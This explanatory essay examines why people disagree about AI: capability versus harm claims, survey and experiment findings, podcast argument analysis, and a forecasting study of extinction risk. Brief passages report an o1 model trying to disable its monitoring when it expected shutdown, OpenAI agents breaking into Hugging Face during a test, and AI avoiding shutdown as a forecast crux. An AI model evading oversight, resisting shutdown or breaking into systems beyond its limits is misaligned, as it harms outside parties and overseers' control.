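Inzlicht himself has an objection that better performance wouldn't remove. *Against Frictionless AI*, a paper he wrote with two colleagues, argues that AI may take away the effort that makes thinking, writing and personal relationships worthwhile (discussed in the Decoding the Gurus podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*). The more smoothly AI works, the more of that effort disappears. Evidence about AI's consequences could count against this claim, but greater accuracy wouldn't.

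### How much better would it have to be?

Friis and Riley offered people only one improved AI, and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked about benefits in general. In May, Chan and Kurtis registered an experiment that would measure more precisely what it takes to change someone's mind (*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They planned to randomly assign 1,500 American adults to one of four scenarios. Each scenario involves either weapons or judges, and the AI is either fully autonomous or makes decisions that a human must authorise or can override.

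Participants first choose between the human system and an AI that does equally well. The researchers then improve the AI by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and ask those who still refuse about larger improvements of up to 100%. They do this separately for performance, fairness (or, for weapons, the protection of civilians) and cost. If someone switches when the AI performs 10% better, that improvement is enough to overcome their objection. The researchers call people who refuse every improvement on every measure "never-switchers".

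This would show whether people who resist AI judges, which were among the most repugnant ideas in Friis and Riley's survey, mostly want more proof or don't want AI judges at all. It would also show whether human oversight would lead people who now say they would never switch to AI to accept it at some level of performance. If it does, they object to removing the human, and they would find a perfect AI that decides alone less acceptable than a mediocre one that advises a human judge.

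The experiment also tests whether participants will give up money to express their opposition. The researchers set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in question, and participants can change the amount. They earn a bonus of 75 cents for leaving it unchanged, 50 cents for adding or removing $50, and nothing for doubling or cancelling it. The bonuses are tiny, and the researchers carry out the choice of only one randomly selected participant. Still, giving up the whole bonus to double the donation is slightly stronger evidence of opposition than a survey answer alone.

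Each participant considers either weapons or judges, so the main task can't show whether people who refuse every improvement in one case would also do so in the other. Participants also rate autonomous AI in ten areas of decision-making, and those ratings could give a partial answer.

People can ask each other the experiment's main question in ordinary conversation. If a patient says she would accept an AI diagnosis once it was as reliable as her doctor's, a good trial could address her objection. But if the churchgoer says she would never accept a sermon by an AI, however moving, showing her a better one would not help. The supporter would have to ask what she thinks a sermon is for, and he may find that he agrees with her about sermons and still wants AI to read his scans.

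## How claims about capability and claims about harm get mixed

A patient may oppose using AI to read scans because she fears it will miss her tumour, and a radiologist may oppose it because he fears it will take his job. Their claims about harm rest on opposite claims about capability, since she thinks AI reads scans badly and he thinks it reads them well or soon will. A trial showing that AI now misses almost nothing would therefore give her less reason to worry and him more. Someone who hears both fears as "the dangers of AI" may decide that opponents contradict themselves, or that one good trial has answered them all.

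### Three kinds of harm

Some harms arise because AI fails, such as false citations in a court filing. Others arise because it succeeds, as when it takes work from an illustrator or helps a criminal break into a company's computers. Still others depend little on how well it works. A writer whose books a company used for training without permission has the same complaint whether or not the model works well, and training it uses a lot of electricity either way.

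| Source of the harm | Examples | What a rise in capability does |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails | False citations, false accusations of fraud | Makes each use safer, but may lead people to use AI more and check it less |
| AI succeeds | Displaced work, stronger hacking | Makes the harm greater unless safeguards improve too |
| Companies build and run AI | Use of artists' work without permission, energy demand | Changes little directly, though a better AI attracts more users and so may need more energy |

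Better AI can increase the total harm from failures if more people use it. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI for legal advice and it misleads one in ten, or 100 people. A better version misleads only one in 50, but 10,000 people use it, so it misleads 200. A supporter can truthfully say that the AI is now a fifth as likely to mislead each user, and an opponent can truthfully say that it misleads twice as many people.

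Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that AI's critics, like its promoters, tend to assume that it works. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they identified 283 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Making MIDAS more transparent or harder to misuse would not have solved the problem if it still accused the wrong people.

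Raji and colleagues also describe tasks that no AI could do, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. A face doesn't contain that information, so a more capable model wouldn't reduce the harm from using AI this way, and might increase it by making the results look more convincing.

The researchers deliberately selected failures, so their 283 cases don't show how often AI fails. Their list of failures did reach policymakers through the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces it in its chapter on malfunctions. But the assumption they criticised is still common. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) notes that much research on how people perceive AI's risks presumes that the tools work.

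In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish AI that does harm because it doesn't work as promised, such as software meant to predict who will commit a crime, from AI that can do harm because it works, such as facial recognition used by a repressive government.

### The dispute of December 2024

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted AI's critics into two camps. One camp, mostly outside the industry, thinks AI is "fake and sucks". The other, mostly people who build or study AI, thinks it is "real and dangerous", and Newton agreed with them.

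According to Newton, the "fake and sucks" camp believes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can't lead to superintelligence because they predict text without understanding it. He wrote that the camp also believes that making the models bigger brings smaller and smaller gains, that these limits are permanent, and that the companies will probably never earn back their investment. The camp concludes that language models will soon fade as the digital collectibles called NFTs did, a view Newton linked to the psychologist Gary Marcus.

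Newton pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users as evidence that AI was real, along with what AI had done that year, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. He also quoted Amazon's chief security officer to show that AI was dangerous. The officer said hostile attempts on the company's systems had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day in six or seven months. That figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many involved AI or how many succeeded. Newton's larger worry was that people who expect the bubble to burst won't prepare for what AI might do.

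In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Gary Marcus called the choice between stupid AI and dangerous AI a false dichotomy, because a stupid AI can be dangerous too. A model with no grasp of facts can still write propaganda, and one that makes things up could choose the wrong target for a weapon. Marcus considered language models wildly overrated but already harmful. He expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, though not soon, and agreed with Newton that society should prepare now. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about progress slowing down was reason enough to prepare.

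Each of Newton's labels combines a claim about AI's capability, such as "fake" or "real," with a claim about its harm, such as "dangerous." His scheme leaves out people who think that AI works badly and is dangerous, as Marcus does, and people who think that it works well and is fairly safe, as many enthusiasts do.

David Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, made the same objection in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, using ShotSpotter as an example. The company sells sensors that detect gunfire and tell the police where it came from. In 2012, *The New York Times* covered a debate about whether the sensors, which were assumed to work, invaded people's privacy. In 2024, it covered an audit that found they wasted New York officers' time. Karpf distinguishes technology that works as intended but has unexpected results on a large scale from technology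 that institutions come to depend on even though nobody has fixed its flaws. More accurate sensors might have satisfied the auditors, but they would have worried privacy campaigners more.

The educator Benjamin Riley, in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, tried to describe the sceptics more fairly (he isn't the Riley of the study of 940 occupations). He counted nine kinds:

- cognitive scientists who doubt that language models reason well
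- linguists and neuroscientists who study how the models process language
- critics of AI art and literature
- teachers and others who are wary of AI in education
- scholars who see AI as a tool of oppression
- "neo-Luddite" commentators who attack the industry's business model
- sceptics of AI doom, including Narayanan and Kapoor
- people who explain how the models work and where they fail
- Marcus, who fits several of these groups

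Benjamin Riley then asked whether each group except Marcus thinks AI is fake or sucks. He answered "no" for seven of the eight and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. Riley is a sceptic himself and judged the groups' views without surveying anyone. Still, his point about education is hard to dispute. If AI were fake, teachers wouldn't have to worry about students using it to avoid thinking, because that harm depends on AI doing homework well.

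### What became of the capability claims

Several of the sceptics' capability claims haven't lasted. Language models didn't fade as NFTs did, and ChatGPT now has three times as many weekly users as when Newton wrote. Marcus never predicted that language models would disappear, but he said in 2024 that nobody had robustly solved their problems with mathematical reasoning. He suspected that newer models had just learned his published examples and would still fail on slight variations. That suspicion was reasonable at the time, but memorisation can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, because there was no earlier proof to memorise.

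In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, his second reply to Newton, Marcus argued that progress had already slowed after 2022 and listed his successful predictions. He also admitted that AI had mastered one language test sooner than he expected. His expectation of a long slowdown now looks wrong. His narrower claim, that more data and computing power wouldn't be enough on their own, is harder to judge because much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning.

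As late as October 2025, Salvaggio called AI "hopelessly stupid" in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* and argued that its apparent improvements were often design tricks that make users trust it more. Fluent writing can fool a reader, but a program that checks every step of a proof will reject a false one however well it is written.

Supporters have been wrong too. Karpf recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf complains that people forgive such mistakes more readily in those who build technology than in those who criticise it.

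The table sets some of the critics' capability claims beside harm claims that don't depend on them.

| Critic | Capability claim | How it stands in late 2026 | Harm claim that doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | It is far too early to worry about losing control of AI | Overtaken, since agents have broken into outside systems | Faulty systems accuse innocent people |
| Marcus | AI can't reliably reason about mathematics | Overtaken by proofs of famous conjectures | People use AI for deepfakes and propaganda |
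| Karpf | AI can't replace a radiologist or a lawyer | Holds for whole jobs so far, though AI does more of the tasks | Public bodies buy tools that don't work |
| Salvaggio | Apparent improvements are often design tricks | Overtaken in mathematics and programming | Companies shape AI to suit their own goals |

Supporters can be right about everything AI is able to do without answering any claim about harm. For example, a model's ability to prove theorems doesn't make it less useful for making propaganda. Likewise, critics' concern about deepfakes doesn't support their forecasts about AI's ability in mathematics.

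### Useless, yet a threat to jobs

Supporters sometimes accuse opponents of contradicting themselves by saying both that AI is useless and that it takes people's jobs. A book review in The Philosophical Salon similarly accuses the book of switching between two claims that need incompatible premises, depending on which is convenient. The reviewer adds that if AI doesn't work and people are just too gullible to notice, the problem lies less with AI than with humanity.

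The accusation about jobs depends on an unstated premise:

1. AI does the job badly.
2. Employers replace people only with something that does the job at least as well.
3. Therefore, employers won't replace people with AI.

An opponent can consistently say that AI does the job badly and that employers will use it anyway, as long as she doesn't think employers will insist that it match human quality, which they often have no reason to do. The table gives invented monthly figures for a customer service job.

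| Who does the job | Value to the employer | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| A mediocre AI | $2,500 | $300 | $2,200 |
| A worthless AI | $0 | $300 | −$300 |

The mediocre AI's work is worth half as much as the employee's, but her employer gains $1,200 a month by switching to it. Customers get worse answers and the employee loses her job. She may well call the AI useless, and she has a point as far as the customers are concerned, but the AI is useful to her employer.

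There is some evidence that buyers accept bad technology. Karpf thinks investors favour generative AI that cuts costs but lowers quality. Police departments spent millions on ShotSpotter, and Raji and colleagues mention that New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition even though its trial had a reported error rate of 100%. These two cases show that buyers can badly misjudge a product, but neither shows that the product replaced any workers. An employer who believes the advertising could still dismiss staff before finding out whether AI can do their work.

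The job figures so far suggest that employers don't usually replace people with AI that hardly works. If they often did, young people should be losing out just as much in jobs that AI does badly, but the clearest losses are among young workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Bad work also costs an employer money when customers leave or a court imposes a fine. This matters less where people can't go elsewhere, as Michigan's benefit claimants couldn't.

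A narrower version of the charge of contradiction holds. Someone who says AI is worthless even to employers and will permanently replace a large share of workers has to explain why so many employers would keep losing $300 a month. It is equally hard to believe both that the AI industry will soon collapse because nobody wants its products and that those products will take over most office work. Opponents can avoid the contradiction by saying that AI does the work worse than a person, or that customers are the ones harmed, instead of calling it useless.

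Critics of AI would be more persuasive if they kept claims about harm separate from claims about capability. Danilo Campos, quoted by Willison (2023), warned that calling AI useless destroys a critic's credibility with everyone who has found it useful. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, instead grants that AI tools can be handy, but thinks this is a feeble justification for the harmful ways companies develop and train them.

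### How dislike affects judgements of risk and benefit

People may also mix up capability and harm because they judge both by how they feel about AI. Psychologists call this mental shortcut the *affect heuristic*. People judge how risky or beneficial something is by how much they like it, so someone who dislikes AI will tend to see more risk and less benefit in it, even if her dislike comes from something else, such as the use of artists' work.

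Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this idea in two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including pesticides, cars and alcohol. About half of them had only five seconds for each rating. If people rely on their feelings when they are in a hurry, those who see more risk in something should be more likely to see less benefit in it. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlations were −0.71 and close to zero.

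In the second experiment, more than 200 American students read short texts that covered only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention any benefits.

The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of all cases. When they did, the other rating moved in the direction the theory predicts 45% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

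Recent surveys show the same pattern for AI. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people in Germany each rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do or be within ten years. The riskier a statement seemed on average, the less useful it seemed (a correlation of −0.52). People who saw more risk in AI overall saw less benefit in it (−0.64). *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that AI experts also tended to see less benefit where they saw more risk, though perceived risk had less influence on their overall opinion of AI than on the public's.

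These surveys are weaker evidence than the experiments, because people can have good reasons to think a use of AI is both risky and useless. Many people also don't follow the pattern. Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived benefits and risks separately because someone may consider AI high in both. According to *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a growing number of studies find people who do. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* found that people who saw more risk in medical AI had a somewhat more favourable attitude to it, which the researchers hadn't expected.

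The German survey also suggests a limit to how far feelings affect beliefs about AI. Whether people expected something to happen was almost unrelated to whether they liked the idea (a correlation of 0.05 across the statements). Misuse by criminals was among the developments they most expected, and they rated it the worst of all. So dislike seems to go with a low opinion of AI's usefulness, but not with a belief that AI will achieve little.

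Opinions about AI can also affect how people judge a particular piece of work. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), participants rated how logical texts were, and their ratings depended mainly on whether they already believed that AI can reason. An illustrator's anger about how companies trained their models may therefore make her sincerely find AI pictures uglier. A supporter who responds by defending the pictures doesn't address the training practices that made her angry.

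### Does a cleverer AI seem safer?

Telling people that an AI is intelligent can also change what they think it will do to them. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments on this with about 3,900 people, mainly British. In one, participants read about either a fictional AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and were told that experts had found its or his intelligence, or morality, to be very low or extremely high. Participants expected the highly intelligent AI to be more moral than the unintelligent one, and the same was true for Tom.

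Participants might have meant only that an intelligent AI understands moral rules better. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence (such as knowing the rules and predicting the results of an action) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help others and avoid harm). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were.

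Participants rated the AI or Tom before and after a scientific breakthrough that raised intelligence from very low to very high. Their rating of the AI's moral motivation rose by nearly two points on a seven-point scale, and their trust in it rose by about two. Trust in Tom, who had taken a pill that made him smarter, hardly changed.

Many AI safety researchers think it is risky to infer that a more intelligent AI will be more moral. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good intentions. Today's more capable models do tend to match human moral judgements better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' work on safety training. People who believe that morality comes with intelligence may see less need for that work.

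Higher intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in some of the experiments, less dangerous in others, and made no difference in the rest. In the last experiment, participants expected the same leap in intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. This makes sense if they thought the AI would mean well but could do more damage if something went wrong. A company that announces a more intelligent model may therefore both reassure and frighten the same person.

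These experiments don't show how people would react to a small improvement in a chatbot they already use. OmegaAI was imaginary, and participants knew little about it except how intelligent it was. When its intelligence started out very low, they could reasonably trust it more after it improved, just as they would trust a car more once its brakes worked.

### Switching between present and future AI

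A claim about what AI can do now needs different evidence from a claim about what it will do in ten years, but people often move from one to the other without noticing. Salvaggio describes conference speakers who suggest that AI has disrupted the market less than expected, then answer questions as though it were already causing an economic upheaval. He worries that constant talk of superhuman AI within six to ten years makes today's systems seem reliable enough for uses they aren't ready for. A hospital manager who hears that AI will outperform doctors by 2035, for example, might buy an emergency department tool that makes too many mistakes today, and those mistakes would harm patients.

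People also make the opposite mistake and treat today's failures as permanent. Newton cites the blogger Scott Alexander's account of how this goes:

1. A company shows a new AI doing amazing things.
2. A critic finds a simple task that it fails and says that the task requires real intelligence.
3. A later model does the task.
4. The critic finds a slightly harder task that the later model fails.

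Marcus objects that companies may train the later model on the examples the critic published. This could explain the model's success on some tasks, while a real gain in capability could explain it on others. Testing the model on new examples of the same kind would show which explanation applies to a given task.

Thompson (2026), in *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, found the debate in February still divided between people who call AI "billionaire-hyped vaporware" and people who expect it to automate all white-collar work within 12 months. The first group is mainly judging what companies have delivered, while the second is forecasting future products. A disappointing chatbot is evidence about the present, but it is weak evidence about the coming year unless one also knows how fast such products are improving.

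AI companies have trouble talking about present and future AI at the same time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that when they promise that today's AI will transform people's lives, many Americans look at their own experience and wonder why it gets so much attention. When companies warn that future AI could be far more powerful, people ask why the companies are racing to build it.

### Warnings that also advertise

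The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's account of how powerful its product is, then warns about that power. Raji and colleagues give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for claiming to target voters according to their personalities. Its product turned out to be "barely better than chance" at assigning personality scores. Critics who warned that it could control elections had therefore repeated its sales pitch. They could have objected to its use of people's Facebook data without relying on that pitch.

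A company's warnings about its own product can work in a similar way, because a model that could escape control or help hackers must be very capable. Newton mentions an OpenAI document describing tests of its model o1. When there were signs that the model would be shut down and was being monitored, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Newton found this somewhat concerning. But OpenAI had just launched a $200-a-month subscription with access to its most powerful model, and he feared that sceptics would see only a desperate attempt to raise money.

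Karpf thinks technology leaders often make predictions to attract money or get their way. When Elon Musk said that his tunnelling company would make high-speed rail irrelevant, for instance, Karpf saw an attempt to block a public project. He therefore suggests judging predictions more strictly when the person making them is more powerful.

That is sensible advice about whom to believe, but it doesn't show whether a particular prediction is true. A warning can be both good advertising and correct. It is more credible if the speaker gives something up to make it, as when a researcher resigns over it, or if outsiders can check it. Vinsel also wrote about "wishful worries", fears that can come true only once a technology works. In 2022, Raji and colleagues put the fear of losing control of AI in this category. A worry can stop being wishful when the technology improves, so critics need to recheck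 the label from time to time.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Axios, the incident had already alarmed Washington when Anthropic insiders issued their warnings in September. Supporters and opponents can both cite it without relying on OpenAI's word. Supporters can cite it as evidence of how capable the agents are, since they got into a real company's systems, while opponents can cite it as evidence of harm, since that company had no part in building them.

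The agents caused harm because they were good at breaking in and OpenAI failed to contain them. More skilled agents could do more damage next time, while better containment would make another break-in less likely. So if a supporter says the next model will be better, the opponent should ask whether he means better at hacking or better at staying within its limits.

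## Where recorded arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the arguments in hundreds of recorded interviews. They wanted to know how often optimists and pessimists about AI actually contradict each other and, when they do, which part of the argument they disagree about.

The interviews come from Lex Fridman's podcast, on which scientists, executives and writers talk for two or three hours at a time, often about AI. The researchers took nearly all the episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and had the models do the following:

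1. Summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. List the guest's conclusions and the *premises* behind them. A premise is a statement on which a conclusion rests. If an argument made sense only with a premise the guest hadn't stated, the models added it and marked it as implicit.
3. Sort the premises into five types.
4. Label each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

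A DeepSeek model and a Claude model did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, most based on four to seven premises.

### Five types of premise

The examples in this table come from four guests: Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI; the investor Ray Dalio; Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika; and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman.

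| Type | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What is or was the case | Every technological revolution eliminates some jobs and creates others (Altman) |
| Forecast | What will happen | AI will make many jobs go away (Altman) |
| Cause | What leads to what | Automation produces wealth gaps (Dalio) |
| Definition | What a word covers | True connection means being deeply seen and understood (Kuyda) |
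| Value | What is good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI (Huberman) |

Facts make up 40.9% of all premises, and causes make up 28.4%. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts aloud, but the models had to infer 42.5% of the values and 39.7% of the definitions. In ordinary conversation, someone who says that AI will put illustrators out of work rarely adds that this would be bad, because she assumes everyone agrees.

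One disagreement can produce several others. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the danger of catastrophe, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. The models' analysis identified seven conflicts between their premises. For example, LeCun expects AI to become superintelligent gradually and thinks developers can add safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving until it modifies itself, and he thinks lasting safety would take software with no bugs for a hundred years or more.

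The models classified each conflict by whether it would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy settled another one. They classified the dispute over safeguards as *derivative* and the one over how AI will develop as a *root* disagreement, predicting that agreement on AI's development would end the dispute over safeguards. The other two roots were whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people's past success in countering new dangers is relevant to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

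Applying this test takes considerable judgement. Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still doubt that the safeguards would work, which would make the second dispute a root too.

### Opposite conclusions that are compatible

The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about a topic with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same guest. They then used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions, and counted a disagreement only if the answer was no.

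| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs that contradict each other | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 9,182 | 7,526 | 82.0% |
| Employment | 2,358 | 869 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 265 | 25.7% |

On employment and relationships, most pairs of opposing conclusions don't contradict each other. For example, some guests argued that AI companions relieve loneliness, while others argued that companies can exploit people's attachment to an AI to manipulate them, and a person can believe both.

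The rate is probably much higher for extinction because the question is narrower. Optimists and pessimists are usually both talking about whether a very powerful AI would escape human control. "AI and jobs" covers which jobs will go, how soon, who will gain and what governments should do, so a person can easily be hopeful about one and worried about another.

These figures approximate how often people talk past each other, but the researchers paired statements from guests who weren't in conversation, and the statements could be years apart. Two guests in the same room might have noticed they were answering different questions and moved on to something they did disagree about.

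Even the 36.9% may be too high, because the researchers designed this check to miss as few disagreements as possible. One of their published disagreements pairs the economist Paul Krugman, who concluded that a universal basic income isn't currently warranted because robots aren't taking all our jobs, with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who concluded that AI will displace routine jobs over the next 15 to 20 years. Someone could easily agree with both by opposing a basic income now and expecting to need one later.

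The check can also miss disagreements that matter. The models didn't count differences of emphasis, so by this standard a person who says AI will speed up cancer research doesn't disagree with one who says it will ruin illustrators. Each may accept the other's claim, but they could still vote for different laws because one cares more about patients and the other more about illustrators.

### What the contradictions are about

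For the pairs that do contradict each other, Koçak and colleagues compared how often each type of premise was a root of the disagreement with how often guests used that type overall. If guests were equally likely to clash over any premise, the two shares would match. The table gives each type's share of roots in percent, with its share of premises in brackets.

| Type | Extinction | Employment | Relationships |
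|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Forecasts | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Causes | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Definitions | 4.0 (5.5) | 0.2 (2.5) | 10.4 (4.1) |
| Values | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 29.6 (25.6) |

Nearly half the root disagreements about employment are over forecasts, mainly whether AI will affect jobs as earlier machines did. Optimists argue that earlier machines destroyed jobs but people always found new kinds of work. Pessimists reply that those machines mostly left the thinking to people, so workers could move to jobs that required it, whereas AI can think too. The job figures so far can't settle this because both sides are talking mainly about AI that is more capable than today's.

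Facts are under-represented among the points of disagreement on all three topics, so correcting an opponent's facts usually wouldn't resolve the dispute. This is partly because speakers choose facts that nobody would dispute. For instance, one of Yampolskiy's premises is that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. LeCun has no reason to deny this, because he can reject the argument by denying that controlling AI is a similar problem.

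Values and definitions each make up a larger share of the roots than of the premises in arguments about relationships. The difference could be due to chance, because only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions deal with this topic. But one pair of arguments illustrates a disagreement rooted in values or definitions. Kuyda said that 80% of conversations with her chatbot make users feel better straight away. Huberman doesn't dispute that figure in his argument. He would rather people had each other, so a study that found 90% wouldn't answer his objection.

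### Altman and Dalio

Altman and Dalio both expect machines to take over jobs. Altman thinks AI will eliminate many jobs, improve others and create new ones that are hard to imagine today. He expects society and individuals to become much richer, thinks it is good to move people from worse jobs to better ones, and concludes that the change is no cause for concern. Dalio agrees that automation is good on average, but he thinks it also creates gaps in wealth and opportunity, and he wants the country to treat it as an emergency that needs a serious plan.

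A pollster who asked them whether AI will eliminate jobs would get the same answer twice. The models found four root disagreements behind their different conclusions:

- Will most people share in the gains, or will the gains go to a few? (cause)
- Will the losses correct themselves, or will they last unless the government acts? (cause)
- Is the change desirable on the whole, given the harm it may do to social stability? (value)
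- Does it call for urgent action even if the average person benefits? (value)

Suppose ten workers each earn $50,000 a year (all figures here are invented). After AI arrives, seven earn $80,000 and three earn $20,000. The average has risen to $62,000, so Altman and Dalio are both right that automation is good on average. They disagree about whether losses correct themselves, and economists could look for evidence by tracking the three lower-paid workers for five years. It would support Altman's view if they found new work and got back to $50,000 without help, and Dalio's if they were still at $20,000.

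No such study could show what the other seven owe the three in the meantime. Two people who accept every figure in the example could still disagree about that. One might think five hard years for three people are acceptable if seven people gain a lot, while the other might think the seven should give up part of their $30,000 raise.

Many economists seem closer to Dalio on whether things will work out without intervention. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed a statement in July calling for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people. The statement reflects what the signatories expect, but it is not evidence of how displaced workers will fare.

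Half of the roots of Altman and Dalio's disagreement are about values, compared with 6.7% in the employment debate as a whole. None of the roots are forecasts, although six of the pair's 15 premises are. If the two were equally likely to clash over any premise, about 40% of the roots would be forecasts.

Some of their disagreement may also come from the models' interpretation of their arguments. Altman's premise was that society and individuals would become much richer. In the models' version, most people would share in the gains. But a country can get richer while the gap between rich and poor widens, so he and Dalio could both be right. The other three roots rest on premises that Dalio never stated. One inferred premise, for instance, is that the harm won't go away without deliberate policy. That is a reasonable guess, since he wants an emergency plan, but he might have put it differently.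 Dalio was also speaking about automation in episode 54, years before ChatGPT, while Altman appeared in episode 367.

### Checking the models

Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted from 30 of the summaries. They accepted 196 without reservation and found none that were invented. This check didn't cover the later comparisons between guests, where the models were less consistent. On employment, both the DeepSeek and the Claude model had found only 69.3% of the conflicts in the final results.

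Some of the labels are also doubtful. The models compared Mark Zuckerberg, who looks forward to meetings with lifelike AI team members, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls machines that capture human intimacy psychological and social "weapons of mass destruction". They classed this as a disagreement about facts. But calling something a weapon of mass destruction also condemns it, so the share of disagreements about values may be higher than the table shows.

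A more serious limitation is that the guests aren't typical of people who argue about AI. Fridman chooses them, many work in technology or research, and the researchers acknowledge that the conversations tend towards scientific and technical arguments. Some common complaints about AI hardly come up. Of the 3,215 topic labels the models assigned to the conclusions, only 15 were for copyright and creative rights and 18 for environmental and energy costs.

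### Why values may matter more to other people

Podcast guests are usually there to explain how AI works and where it is heading, so it isn't surprising that they disagree mostly about causes and forecasts. But an illustrator who loses her commissions may share all her publisher's forecasts about AI covers and still think it wrong that he keeps the savings while she bears the loss.

In surveys of moral opposition, most people who oppose uses such as AI art say that no benefit would change their minds, which also suggests that values matter more outside the podcast. If they mean this literally, their opposition can't be fundamentally based on a forecast.

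Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, that included 401 members of the American public and 69 leading economists. On average, the public put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 59%, and the economists put it at 61%. But 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists.

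The survey shows that two groups with almost the same expectations of AI's progress can want very different policies. The public may value secure work more than the economists do. The economists may also expect a job guarantee to do more damage to the economy, which would be a disagreement about the policy's effects. The survey can't separate these explanations.

### Eight weeks of arguing about extinction

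If people mainly disagree about causes and forecasts, a long and careful discussion might bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried participants were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent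 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median chance of catastrophe at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The discussion accounts for only part of the worried group's five-point drop. Six members of the group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

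Sceptical and worried participants could each summarise the other group's arguments well, so they weren't talking past each other. They also largely agreed about capability. The typical sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the typical worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, including whether AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction and whether even a very advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone.

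The organisers also asked both groups to look for *cruxes*, events observable by about 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that helps to explain why even a good crux achieves so little. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it does, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The two outcomes average out to her present view:

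0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

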